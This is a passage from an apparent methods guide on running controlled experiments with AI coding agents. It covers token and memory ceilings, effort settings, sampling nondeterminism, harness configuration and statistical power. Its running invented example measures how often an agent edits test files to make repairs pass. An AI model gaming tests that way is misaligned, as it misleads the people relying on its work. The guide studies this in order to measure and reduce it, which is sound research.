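With a limit of 1,024 tokens, high effort would appear to improve accuracy by 20 points. With 2,048 tokens, it would appear to lower accuracy by 16 points, and with 4,096 or more the two settings are practically equal. Every answer the model completed at high effort was correct, and all its failures at limits up to 4,096 were replies that the limit cut off. The comparison therefore reflects which replies fit within the limit more than how well the model reasons.

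The advantage of low effort at 2,048 tokens is fairly well supported, since 11 problems were solved only at low effort and one only at high effort (p = 0.006). The evidence for high effort's advantage at 1,024 tokens is weaker. Its p-value of 0.035 comes from one of several comparisons, and it is strange that the setting that produces more reasoning did better under the tighter limit. Liu does not explain this. The experiment used one model and limited output tokens, so it does not show how often such reversals occur in whole agent runs.

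AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a related pattern in agents with much larger budgets, where newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones. The gap between two models therefore depends on the budget. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeds 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert around 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at the same success rate rose to around 4 hours.

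In AISI's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. A fixed token limit is therefore most likely to cut off runs on the longest tasks. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If the 40 repositories in the invented experiment include some long repairs, most runs on those repairs would score 0 under both conditions when the limit is low. The estimate of D would then mostly reflect the short repairs, even though it averages over all 40 repositories.

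### Memory and processors

Machine limits work similarly but are easier to overlook, because the harness often records the result as a crash. A container has a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for it, and a hard limit, at which the machine kills it. While setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic noticed that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its system had set both the allocation and the limit to the resources that the benchmark specifies for each task, so a brief peak in memory use could end a run.

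Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six settings, from this strict one to no limit at all, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Container errors fell from 5.8% under the strict setting to 2.1% when containers could use three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% without limits. Success rates did not differ detectably between the strict and threefold settings (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold setting and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let agents use methods that were impossible under the tighter limits.

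One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some LLMs start by installing a large collection of data science packages, which under a strict limit exhausts the memory before they write any code. Others program the mathematics directly and need little memory, so the limit helps determine which approach succeeds. The effect may be small for ordinary bug repairs. In another test, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These results come from Anthropic's own blog post, and the company has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

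Anthropic varied the limit and kept the agent the same, so its experiment does not show how a change of instructions interacts with a limit. In the invented experiment, for example, an agent that is not allowed to edit the tests might run the full test suite more often to find out why they fail, and a strict memory limit would then kill more B runs than A runs.

Anthropic recommends setting the hard limit on machine resources above the guaranteed allocation and choosing the gap so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specification met this test. Small experiments are so noisy that almost any gap would pass, so the test is informative only with enough runs.

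### Equal tokens, equal cost or room to finish

Experimenters have three main ways to set fair limits for two conditions. They can give both the same number of tokens, cap both at the same cost, or set the limits high enough that few runs reach any of them.

Giving each condition the same number of tokens makes sense when an experiment compares different ways of using computation. On HotPotQA, Simhadri compared an agent that makes a single attempt with one that criticises its work and tries again. Retrying raised accuracy from 38.3% to 46.0%, but it also took about five times as many tokens per question (46,567 rather than 9,162). The retrying agent also had an unrealistic advantage, because it stopped as soon as its answer matched the reference. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per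 run, at least ten times the usual amount, and counted input, output and reasoning together. To compare their budgets with published turn and time limits, they measured how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have applied.

Two runs that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because output usually costs more than input and cached input costs much less. A buyer choosing between two agents cares about cost and waiting time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* concludes that token charges alone can rank configurations in the wrong order because they leave out the time users wait. But a dollar limit causes a problem in experiments on behaviour. A run that benefits from a cached prompt can do more before reaching the limit, so the order of the runs could affect how far each agent gets.

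A generous limit is the best choice for the invented experiment, which tests whether the agent edits test files during a complete repair. A limit that stops the repair early would interfere with that test. The higher limit adds little token use if most runs finish early, because an agent that stops after 20 turns does not use the other 60. The results can still include token use as a second outcome. Real users do set limits, so the objection that unlimited runs are unrealistic has some force, and it is a reason to report the result at a realistic limit as well.

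AISI sets different token limits for different purposes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks progress across models released over several years, and deliberately holds the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what current models can do, but without the cap the newest models succeed so often that it could not calculate the task lengths it wanted to track. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still rising at that point. It now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks.

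In its original 2025 measurements of task length, METR gave the models no time limit and a generous token limit. It published new estimates in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks and different evaluation software (METR, 2026). METR attributes only a small share of the changes in its estimates to the software, so changing the software around an agent does not always matter much.

### Setting the ceilings for the 400 runs

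For the invented experiment, the following procedure gives most runs room to finish and reveals whether the remaining ceilings matter.

1. Make pilot runs under both conditions with very high ceilings, on repositories similar to the 40 but not among them. Record the turns, tokens, minutes and peak memory of each run.
2. Set each ceiling well above the largest value that either condition reached. If a condition had 20 pilot runs and later runs resemble them, a new run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the longest, so a ceiling at exactly that value would stop about 5% of runs. Twice the longest is a reasonable starting point.
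3. Let the turn or token ceiling do the work, and use clock time, which depends on server load, only as a safeguard against runs that hang.
4. Write down how to score a stopped run. Save its conversation, its files and the reason it stopped.
5. Report the share of runs that each ceiling stopped, separately for A and B.
6. Calculate the result again at a second ceiling.

Limits set by piloting only condition A could be too low for condition B. Nabi and colleagues' first caps are a reason to also check that every task can at least start under the chosen limits.

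The sixth step often needs no new runs. McFadyen and colleagues plotted success against the number of tokens used so far, which gives the score at every budget up to the highest one. If the harness records the state of the test files after each turn, the experimenter can also calculate what a lower turn ceiling would have produced. Here are invented results from runs with a ceiling of 80 turns.

| Turn ceiling | A runs stopped | B runs stopped | Test edits under A | Test edits under B | Difference (points) |
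|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 85% | 10% | 2% | −8 |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 8% | −22 |
| 40 | 5% | 15% | 43% | 17% | −26 |
| 80 | 1% | 2% | 45% | 20% | −25 |

With a limit of 10 turns, the sentence seems to have a small effect because hardly any agent has reached the tests. From 40 turns on, the difference between A and B barely changes, although B runs are still three times as likely as A runs to hit the 40-turn limit. At 80 turns, the runs stopped by the limit could change the result by at most 1 point in one direction and 2 in the other, which is less than the uncertainty from the agent's randomness.

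This calculation assumes that the ceiling does not affect a run until the run reaches it. If the harness tells the agent how many turns remain, the first 40 turns of a run with an 80-turn ceiling may differ from those of a run with a 40-turn ceiling, so the experimenter has to run the 40-turn ceiling separately. Memory limits also need separate runs, because a log from a machine with more memory does not show what the agent would have tried after a command was killed on a smaller one. One extra block per repository with twice the memory, 80 runs in all, would reveal a large effect of the memory limit but could easily miss an effect of a few points.

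If many runs still reach the highest ceiling, the experimenter can restore their saved conversations and files and let them continue. In the table, this would mean continuing two A runs and four B runs.

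## Which settings must stay the same, and how is that checked?

Even if the limits are high enough for runs in both conditions to finish, the comparison fails if another setting differs between the conditions. Besides its instructions, the agent in the invented experiment has a reasoning effort level, temperature, model version, tool definitions and harness version. Any of these can change between runs even if the experimenter's configuration files don't.

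### Reasoning effort

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Developers offer two ways to control the amount of reasoning. A fixed budget caps the number of reasoning tokens, though the model may stop well before reaching the cap. An effort level is a word such as "low", "medium" or "high". The model is trained to reason more at higher levels, but the amount it uses still varies from problem to problem.

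Either control holds the setting constant, but not the amount of reasoning. If the added sentence makes the agent stop to consider whether a file counts as a test file, B runs will contain more reasoning than A runs at the same setting. The extra reasoning is one of the sentence's effects, so the experimenter shouldn't try to remove it, but it is worth recording.

The setting "high" doesn't allow the same number of tokens on every model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents through LiteLLM, a library that translates requests into each developer's format. For Anthropic's models, LiteLLM translated "high" into a budget of 4,096 tokens. That number came from LiteLLM, so another library could send a different one. OpenAI does not publish how many tokens its levels allow.

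The setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI ran the open model GPT-OSS 120B through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct effort level from OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three levels. The experimenter's files would still have listed three different levels. Running a few trial tasks at the lowest and highest levels would reveal this kind of fault, because the model should use clearly more tokens at the highest.

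### Does higher effort lower accuracy?

Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. To test reasoning effort, they ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 without reasoning and at the 4,096-token setting, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. This produced 36 comparisons, each with the model, harness and benchmark held the same.

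Kapoor and colleagues write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but their results section reports only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36 comparisons. The 21 include ties, and they do not say how many. If three or more were ties, accuracy fell in no more than half of the comparisons.

Even 21 falls and 15 rises would be weak evidence of harm. If higher effort were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although many share tasks and models. The models date from 2025, and for three of the four the comparison was between some reasoning and none. Still, the results show that more effort does not reliably improve an agent. An experimenter who discovers that A and B ran at different effort levels therefore can't correct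 for the mistake afterwards, because the direction of the error is unknown.

### What a token count includes

Developers report token use differently, and the same field can apparently mean different things for two models from one developer. Weinberger and Hozez found this when they tried to reconstruct their bills from the usage data returned with each run. They multiplied the number of tokens of each type (uncached input, cache write, cache read and output) by the price for that type, then compared the total with the actual charge.

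For Claude Sonnet 5, the sum came within 0.2% of the total bill, so the output count seems to include reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the sum fell short by 11.0% of the bill at the lowest effort and 18.3% at the highest, while the reported output stayed at about 780 tokens per run. The shortfall would have paid for 753 more output tokens per run at the lowest effort and 1,283 at the highest. Cache use and the number of turns did not change with effort, so they can't explain the growing gap, and calls to a second model accounted for only a small, constant part of it. Haiku's output count most likely leaves out its reasoning. Weinberger and Hozez inferred this from bills, not documentation, and they had too few Opus 4.8 runs to draw a conclusion about that model.

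If a harness uses this field to stop each run after 1,500 output tokens, the limit would cover reasoning on Sonnet 5. A Haiku run at the highest effort would stay under the limit with 780 reported tokens, despite using around 2,060. Comparing two conditions on one model is safer, but if one condition moves work from visible text into reasoning, reported output can fall even when the agent generates as many tokens in total. Checking the bills for a few runs against the reported tokens would reveal the problem.

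The same figures show that effort levels correspond only loosely to amounts. From the lowest level to the highest, the missing tokens on Haiku 4.5 rose by 70%, while the output of Claude Opus 5 in *Mine Odyssey* more than tripled over the same kind of range. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare the two models directly, but an experimenter can't treat one step in effort as a standard unit.

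### Temperature and seeds

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service picks a token. The temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the service always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model assigned to it.

If an experimenter doesn't set the temperature, the software uses its default. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run the same multiple-choice science test, GPQA Diamond, and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. When it varied prompts and temperatures with GPT-OSS, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions. This result may not hold for agents, because they make many choices in a run and act on each one.

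For the invented experiment, the best temperature is the one at which people ordinarily use the agent, written explicitly into the configuration. A temperature of 0 would reduce the variation between repetitions, but the agent may behave differently at that setting than it does in ordinary use. Providers support different sampling settings, so the experimenter should also confirm that the service accepts the value.

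A seed determines the random draws, so the same seed should select the same tokens if the probabilities are the same. On a shared server, the probabilities often differ slightly between runs, because computers round the results of additions and the total can therefore depend on how the additions are grouped. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and the server may group them differently depending on its hardware and on how many other requests it is handling.

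The rounding usually doesn't change the text. Occasionally two tokens are almost equally probable, and a tiny change is enough to swap them. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so one agent may open the source code first and the other the tests. This can also happen at temperature 0, because rounding can change which token is the most probable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that small differences between the programs that run a model matter little for a single answer but can lead an agent to take a different series of steps. Tools add more variation, for example through timestamps in their output, and some providers don't offer a seed.

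Even a perfectly reliable seed would be of limited use in this design. Five repetitions with the same seed would produce the same run five times, so they wouldn't show how much the agent's behaviour varies. Using one seed for both runs of a block wouldn't reliably match them more closely either, because the extra sentence changes the probabilities from the first token on.

### Versions, fallbacks and folder names

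The experimenter should request a dated model version if one exists and log the name that the service returns. A matching name is necessary but doesn't prove that the model was the same. The model can change unannounced, as described earlier, and Kapoor and colleagues found that services like OpenRouter may, by default, send requests for one model name to copies compressed to different degrees.

Some services pass a request to a second model when the first is overloaded or declines to answer, so one run can contain replies from two models. The simplest solution is to switch this fallback off. If that isn't possible, the harness should log the model name returned with every call, not just once per run. A run that switched models because the service was overloaded can be replaced under the rule for broken runs. That rule can't cover a switch caused by a content filter reacting to the agent's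 words, because the experimental condition may have led to those words.

Harnesses change often. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) warns that coding agents and their extensions update themselves, and that an update can change the system prompt without the experimenter noticing. Weinberger and Hozez used version 2.1.201 of Claude Code in their main experiment. They later ran more tests with version 2.1.220 and reported those results separately.

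The name of the working folder can matter too, because harnesses put it in the prompt and error messages repeat it. Microsoft tested whether agents would choose its cloud service, Azure, when the task didn't name a provider. The agent picked Azure, but the computer's user name was "azureuser" and appeared in every file path, so the evaluators couldn't tell whether the choice reflected the agent's own preference. In other tests, agents working in folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept) skipped authentication and simplified error handling. The operating system also influenced choices, as several of four models given the same prompts picked Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The article describing these tests gives no counts, so it shows that such influences are plausible but not how large they are.

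Every run should use the same neutral folder path, such as /workspace/project. If folders are named after the conditions, an agent in a folder called "B-no-test-edits" gets the prohibition a second time, and the experiment measures the combined effect of the tested sentence and the folder name. A suggestive name that is the same under both conditions is much less harmful. It doesn't create a false difference between them, though it may change how strongly the tested sentence affects the agent.

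The table summarises what to fix and record.

| Setting | Keep the same | Record for every run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Effort level or token budget | Value sent, reasoning tokens if available |
| Model | Dated version and provider | Name requested, name returned for each call |
| Fallback | Switched off | Any change of model, with the reason |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings, stated explicitly | Values sent |
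| Tools | Names, descriptions and accepted inputs | Full definitions as sent |
| Harness | One exact release, automatic updates off | Version number and checksum |
| Machine | Operating system, installed programs, folder and user names | List of versions, working path |

### The rendering trap

The harness turns configuration files into a request, and the server turns the request into the sequence of tokens that the model reads. Nguyen uses the term "rendering trap" for a configuration detail that silently changes this sequence while runs still finish and receive scores.

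Nguyen was developing an agent for a competition and wanted local tests to reproduce the organisers' setup. The local server happened to list its model under a name containing "gemma4", which google-adk looks for when it labels tool results. The tool results therefore got a different role label, which marks the source of a piece of text for the model, even though the agent's own files were unchanged. The difference didn't show in the scores, as the agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two local sessions and 4 and 4 on the competition's hardware.

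Nguyen confirmed the difference by rebuilding the prompts from logs and counting their tokens. The rebuilt prompts matched the server's token counts on 106 of 114 calls with the unintended label and on none with the correct label. A separate problem was that the framework stored the agent's earlier reasoning under one field name, while the server read it only from a field with another name. In a test that removed the field the server reads, all 55 pieces of earlier reasoning disappeared from the prompt.

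Nguyen's 4,620-run experiment on such differences compared the organisers' setup with four altered versions. One changed the role label, one removed the agent's earlier reasoning, one replaced the whole prompt template, and one changed how the harness summarises long histories. Each of the 231 tasks ran four times under each of the five conditions. For each repetition of a task, the five conditions ran back to back, in an order that balanced how often each condition came first, second and so on. Nguyen fixed the analysis plan before the first run.

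The reference setup solved 23.8% of its runs, and none of the altered versions differed detectably from it. The largest estimated difference was a drop of 2.1 percentage points, in the version without earlier reasoning. Intervals widened to account for testing four versions at once allow for a drop of 5.1 points or a gain of 3.5. The tasks also limited what the experiment could show, because 135 of the 231 were not solved under any condition and 13 were solved every time.

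The success rate changed little, but the agent behaved very differently. Without its earlier reasoning, it took 137 seconds per run instead of 78 and produced nearly twice as many tokens. It reached the five-minute limit without solving the task in 11.5% of runs, compared with 1.8% for the reference. When Nguyen treated those runs as missing, the estimated change in success shrank from −2.1 to −1.3 points, so part of it may come from the time limit. These differences could easily have distorted a study of how agents work, as opposed to whether they succeed. The results come from one small model and one agent.

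The experiment is a good model for checking that conditions differ only as intended. A program rebuilt all 75,606 requests and confirmed for every run that the prompts contained the planned change and no other. Nguyen also tested the checking software with 325 deliberate faults. It caught 317 and missed eight template changes that left the number of tokens the same. Comparing the tokens themselves, rather than only counting them, catches these faults.

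Companies that host commercial models rarely show the exact tokens their models receive, but the invented experiment can use a simpler version of the check. For each repository, a program compares the first request of an A run with the first request of a B run. The text, tool definitions and settings should match except for the added sentence. The program then subtracts the input tokens that the service reports for A from those for B. The difference should be about the same for all 40 repositories because the added sentence is the same. If it is 18 tokens for 39 repositories and 240 for the other, that repository's requests differ in some other way.

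### One change against a recorded baseline

An experimenter can build these checks into the software, as Hagar did with TRACE, the program for his study of news citations. TRACE always runs agents in the same release of Pi, an open-source harness. Pi normally loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the computer, but TRACE turns this off so that a researcher's personal setup can't affect the experiment. It logs the full context before each model call, the request as sent, all tool definitions and calls, and the requested and returned model names.

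In the study, only the text of the stored note about the user varied between conditions. The search tool always returned the same ten stored articles for a given question, and a second tool opened saved copies of their pages. The harness placed the note once in each request, just before the question. The effect depended on the note's content and not just its presence, since a note naming a publisher the user likes produced the rise of 33 to 39 percentage points reported earlier, while a note about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect on average across the models.

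The note affected models from different developers differently. Without it, the Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten articles on average, and the OpenAI models between 2.6 and 3.1. Claude would often have cited the preferred publisher anyway, so the note usually moved that publisher up the list. In OpenAI answers, the note often added a publisher that would otherwise have been missing. With GPT-6 Luna, the preferred right-leaning publisher was among the first three citations in 58% of answers with the note, compared with 8% without it.

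Hagar ran all six models at medium effort. This is sound for comparing a note with no note on the same model, but weaker for comparing different models, because medium effort may involve different amounts of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI. The study also can't show whether the notes would have the same influence at low or high effort.

### One common harness or the best harness for each model

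Using one harness for all conditions is the obvious choice when only an instruction changes. Researchers disagree about whether to do the same when the conditions are different models.

Zhu and colleagues argue that models should be compared in a common harness. Harnesses differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. One that they examined adds about 200 words of instructions to the task, and another adds about 2,000, including worked examples and a procedure for revising plans. If a model writes a tool call with a misplaced comma, a strict harness counts an error and a lenient one repairs the call. If each model has its own harness, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model or the harness. Zhu and colleagues compare a common harness to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings in the same air even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. They limit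 the argument to comparisons of models and say that companies should remain free to use their own designs in commercial products.

According to Epoch AI, changing the harness shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers a standard harness sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. It also warns that adapting the harness to each model can turn into tuning for the benchmark.

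The weakness of the wind tunnel comparison is that a harness may suit some models better than others. On a web navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI models were more accurate with SeeAct. Using either as the common harness would have favoured one developer's models. A general-purpose harness isn't neutral either. Harnesses written for a specific benchmark beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another.

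Much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Someone choosing a product needs to know how each model performs in the harness customers will use, while someone adding a model to an existing harness needs a comparison within that harness. Zhu and colleagues also want to attribute the score to the model, and results from a single harness support that claim only if other harnesses would give a similar ranking. Running every model in at least two harnesses would test this, but would at least double the number of runs.

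In the invented experiment, A and B share a model and a harness, so the dispute doesn't affect the estimate of the sentence's effect. It would matter if the experimenter added a second model and claimed that the sentence works better on one model than the other. If each model ran in its own harness, the difference could come from where each harness puts the instruction.

### Effort as a second factor

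Keeping a setting the same makes a comparison fair, but the result then applies only to the value used. Suppose the experimenter runs the repairs at both low and high effort and gets these results (invented for illustration).

| Reasoning effort | Test edits under A | Test edits under B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| High | 44% | 14% | −30 |

The sentence would seem to barely work in an experiment run only at low effort, and to work well in one run only at high effort. Statisticians call the 20-point gap between the two differences an interaction, and because of it the average difference of −20 points is not accurate for either setting.

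An experimenter can add effort to the design in two ways. Each block could contain four runs, one for every combination of condition and effort. Or each block could keep its two runs, A and B, and use the same effort for both, as Weinberger and Hozez did with their four conditions. The second method is usually more practical, provided the shuffled schedule mixes low-effort and high-effort blocks. Blocks stay short, and each difference between A and B still comes from two neighbouring runs, so slow drift hardly affects the interaction. Drift adds more noise to the comparison of low with high effort, because those runs come from different blocks.

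Splitting the 400 runs evenly between two effort levels leaves 100 blocks at each. If the within-block differences vary about equally at both levels, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect over all 200 blocks. An experiment just large enough to detect the effect of the sentence will therefore usually be too small to show whether that effect depends on effort.

Adding effort as a factor is worthwhile when people will use the agent at several effort levels, or when the condition probably works through reasoning. For example, an agent that reasons very little may not follow an instruction to check each file before changing it. Effort can also interact with a ceiling, as in Liu's tests, where the better effort level depended on the output limit. A team that always runs its agent at medium effort can keep that setting fixed and report the result for medium effort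 only. An unsure team can repeat a few blocks at another level, which would reveal the reversal of a large effect but not a modest change in its size.

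## How many tasks and repetitions are needed?

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how often identical runs end differently and how much the condition's effect varies between repositories. Under plausible assumptions, the invented experiment, with its 400 runs, can reliably detect an effect of about 11 percentage points, but not one of 3 points.

### Why identical runs differ

Identical runs differ because the model draws its tokens at random and because of the rounding differences described earlier, which remain at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes the rounding differences to variation in the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. When the batch size changes, so does the order in which the server's programs add numbers. The paper rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor's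 many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to programs that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of these programs took 42 seconds for a job that the standard server finished in 26. Experimenters who run their own server can accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial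 service usually can't make the change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also affect the responses.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs token by token to see how such small differences grow over an agent run. Runs of DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, in a minimal harness first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs, also at temperature 0, another model had to add a method to the web framework Django. The two runs matched for 93 tokens of reasoning, then one agent planned to search for a particular piece of code and the other planned to check the source code. The first agent searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, examined more code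 and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and the first difference in wording may not have decided the outcome. Two agents can phrase their opening thoughts differently and still make the same edit. The comparison of temperatures is firmer evidence. A temperature of 0 did not reduce the variation in scores for any of the six combinations of model and harness, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the minimal harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. An experimenter who chose temperature 0 to reduce the number of repetitions might need just as many and study a weaker agent.

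### Repeated passes through a benchmark

The 60,000 runs in that study come from 12 configurations (three models, two harnesses and two temperatures), each of which made ten passes through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points reported earlier is the difference between the best and worst of the ten passes. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is more useful for planning, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of passes.

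From these figures, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes each of two agents needs for a test at the 5% level to have 80% power. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of experiments where the agents don't differ. With 80% power, it detects a true difference of the stated size in 80% of experiments.

| True difference | Passes per agent, SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
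|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Nine passes for each of two agents require 9,000 runs, and 36 passes require 36,000. Halving the difference the experiment should detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. A statistical check found no clear departure from normality in 11 of the 12 configurations, but it could easily have missed one because each configuration had only ten scores. The calculation also assumes that both agents vary equally and that passes are independent, so that no server fault lowers a whole pass. Most importantly, it treats the 500 tasks as the only ones of interest, so it covers the agents' randomness on those tasks but does not show whether another 500 bugs would produce the same difference.

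### The same agent in two sessions

Nguyen ran one unchanged agent, based on a small Gemma model, on the same 128 tasks in two sessions, with four repetitions per task in each session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.17 percentage points. Over all eight runs per task, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so all the variation between repetitions came from the other 35.

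This explains why the total was so stable. The usual formula for the standard deviation of a percentage treats all 512 runs as having the same chance of success, here 19.5%, and gives 1.75 points. Nguyen's estimate from the variation within tasks is only 1.01 points, because a task that always has the same outcome adds no noise. The proportion of tasks with mixed results differs between agents. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so about 37% would have mixed results.

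An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so eight failures do not prove that the agent can never complete the task. The two sessions also ran on a local workstation, so their agreement is weak evidence of how stable commercial services are.

If the agent never edits tests in half of the 40 repositories, an experimenter may want to replace those with more informative ones. This is legitimate after a separate pilot, although the result then describes repositories in which the agent is prone to edit tests. It is not legitimate to drop tasks after seeing the experiment's results. Nguyen simulated experiments in which a new version of an agent was no better than the old one, and applied a rule for deciding whether to accept it. The rule wrongly accepted the new version in fewer than 2% of the experiments, but in 32% to 41% when the experimenter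 dropped the worst tasks afterwards.

### The variance of the estimated effect

In an experiment with J tasks and K repetitions of each condition on each task, the estimated effect is uncertain because the true effect varies between tasks and because a few runs measure it imprecisely on each task. Let t² be the variance of the true effect across tasks, and w the average variance between repetitions of the same condition on the same task. For an outcome of 0 or 1, w is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a 1 for a given task and condition.

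On one task, averaging K runs leaves a variance of about w/K for each condition. The difference between two conditions has the sum of their variances, 2w/K. The variation of the effect across tasks adds t², and averaging over J independent tasks divides the total by J:

variance of the estimated effect = (t² + 2w/K)/J.

The invented experiment has J = 40 and K = 5. Suppose w = 0.12 and t² = 0.01, so the sentence's effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across repositories. The variance is then (0.01 + 0.048)/40 = 0.00145, and its square root, the standard error, is 3.8 percentage points. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power for an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power), or 10.7 points. An expected effect of 25 points is well above that.

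The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same values of t² and w.

| Tasks | Repetitions per condition | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 400 | 3.8 | 10.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 80 | 5 | 800 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 4.7 | 13.1 |

These figures are slightly optimistic for small numbers of tasks, especially ten, because the experimenter also has to estimate the variance from the data.

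Using the same tasks for both conditions makes much smaller effects detectable. Suppose A ran on 40 repositories and B on 40 others, again with five repetitions. Some bugs make it more tempting to edit tests than others, and these differences would no longer cancel. If the probability of a test edit has a variance of 0.0675 between repositories, the standard error is √[(2 × 0.0675 + 2 × 0.12/5)/40], or about 6.8 points. The smallest detectable effect would be 18.9 points for the same 400 runs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise advises comparing two systems item by item because the matched differences are less uncertain.

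w and t² are guesses until the experimenter has pilot data. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' study was 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which corresponds to w = 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. Nguyen's 1.01 points over 512 runs corresponds to about 0.05, and with that value the invented experiment could detect a difference of 7.7 points. Both figures describe variation in task success, and test edits may vary more or less.

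There is less evidence on t². If the effect had a standard deviation of 20 points across repositories instead of 10, the detectable effect would rise from 10.7 to 13.1 points. Researchers can estimate t² from a pilot by taking the variance of the observed differences across tasks and subtracting 2w/K, the part that comes from the agent's randomness. The estimate will be rough if the pilot has only a few tasks.

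Whether the calculation should include t² depends on the claim. D, as defined at the start of the experiment, is an average over these 40 repositories. If the claim is only about them, the t² term drops out, which lowers the standard error to 3.5 points and the detectable effect to 9.7. If the claim is about similar repositories in general, t² must stay, and the 40 should resemble a random sample of such repositories.

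The same distinction applies to the estimate that 36 passes are needed to detect a one-point difference. If effects varied across the 500 tasks with t² = 0.01, the smallest average effect that 36 passes could detect in the wider population of tasks would be about 1.6 points. More passes could not lower this below about 1.25 points.

### More tasks or more repetitions?

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend using a fixed budget to run as many tasks as possible, and adding repetitions only when no more tasks are available. They tested models on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Most of the models answered every question 64 times.

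Their argument starts from the variance of a single agent's score over J tasks with K repetitions each, b/J + w/(JK), where b is the variance between tasks and w is the variance between repetitions of the same task. If the total number of runs, JK, is fixed, the second term stays the same and only more tasks can reduce the first. In their example of 400 runs with b five times as large as w, using 100 tasks with four repetitions gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks with 40. A ratio of five is higher than any they measured, but with the lowest ratio in their main results, about 0.44, the reduction would still be 61%.

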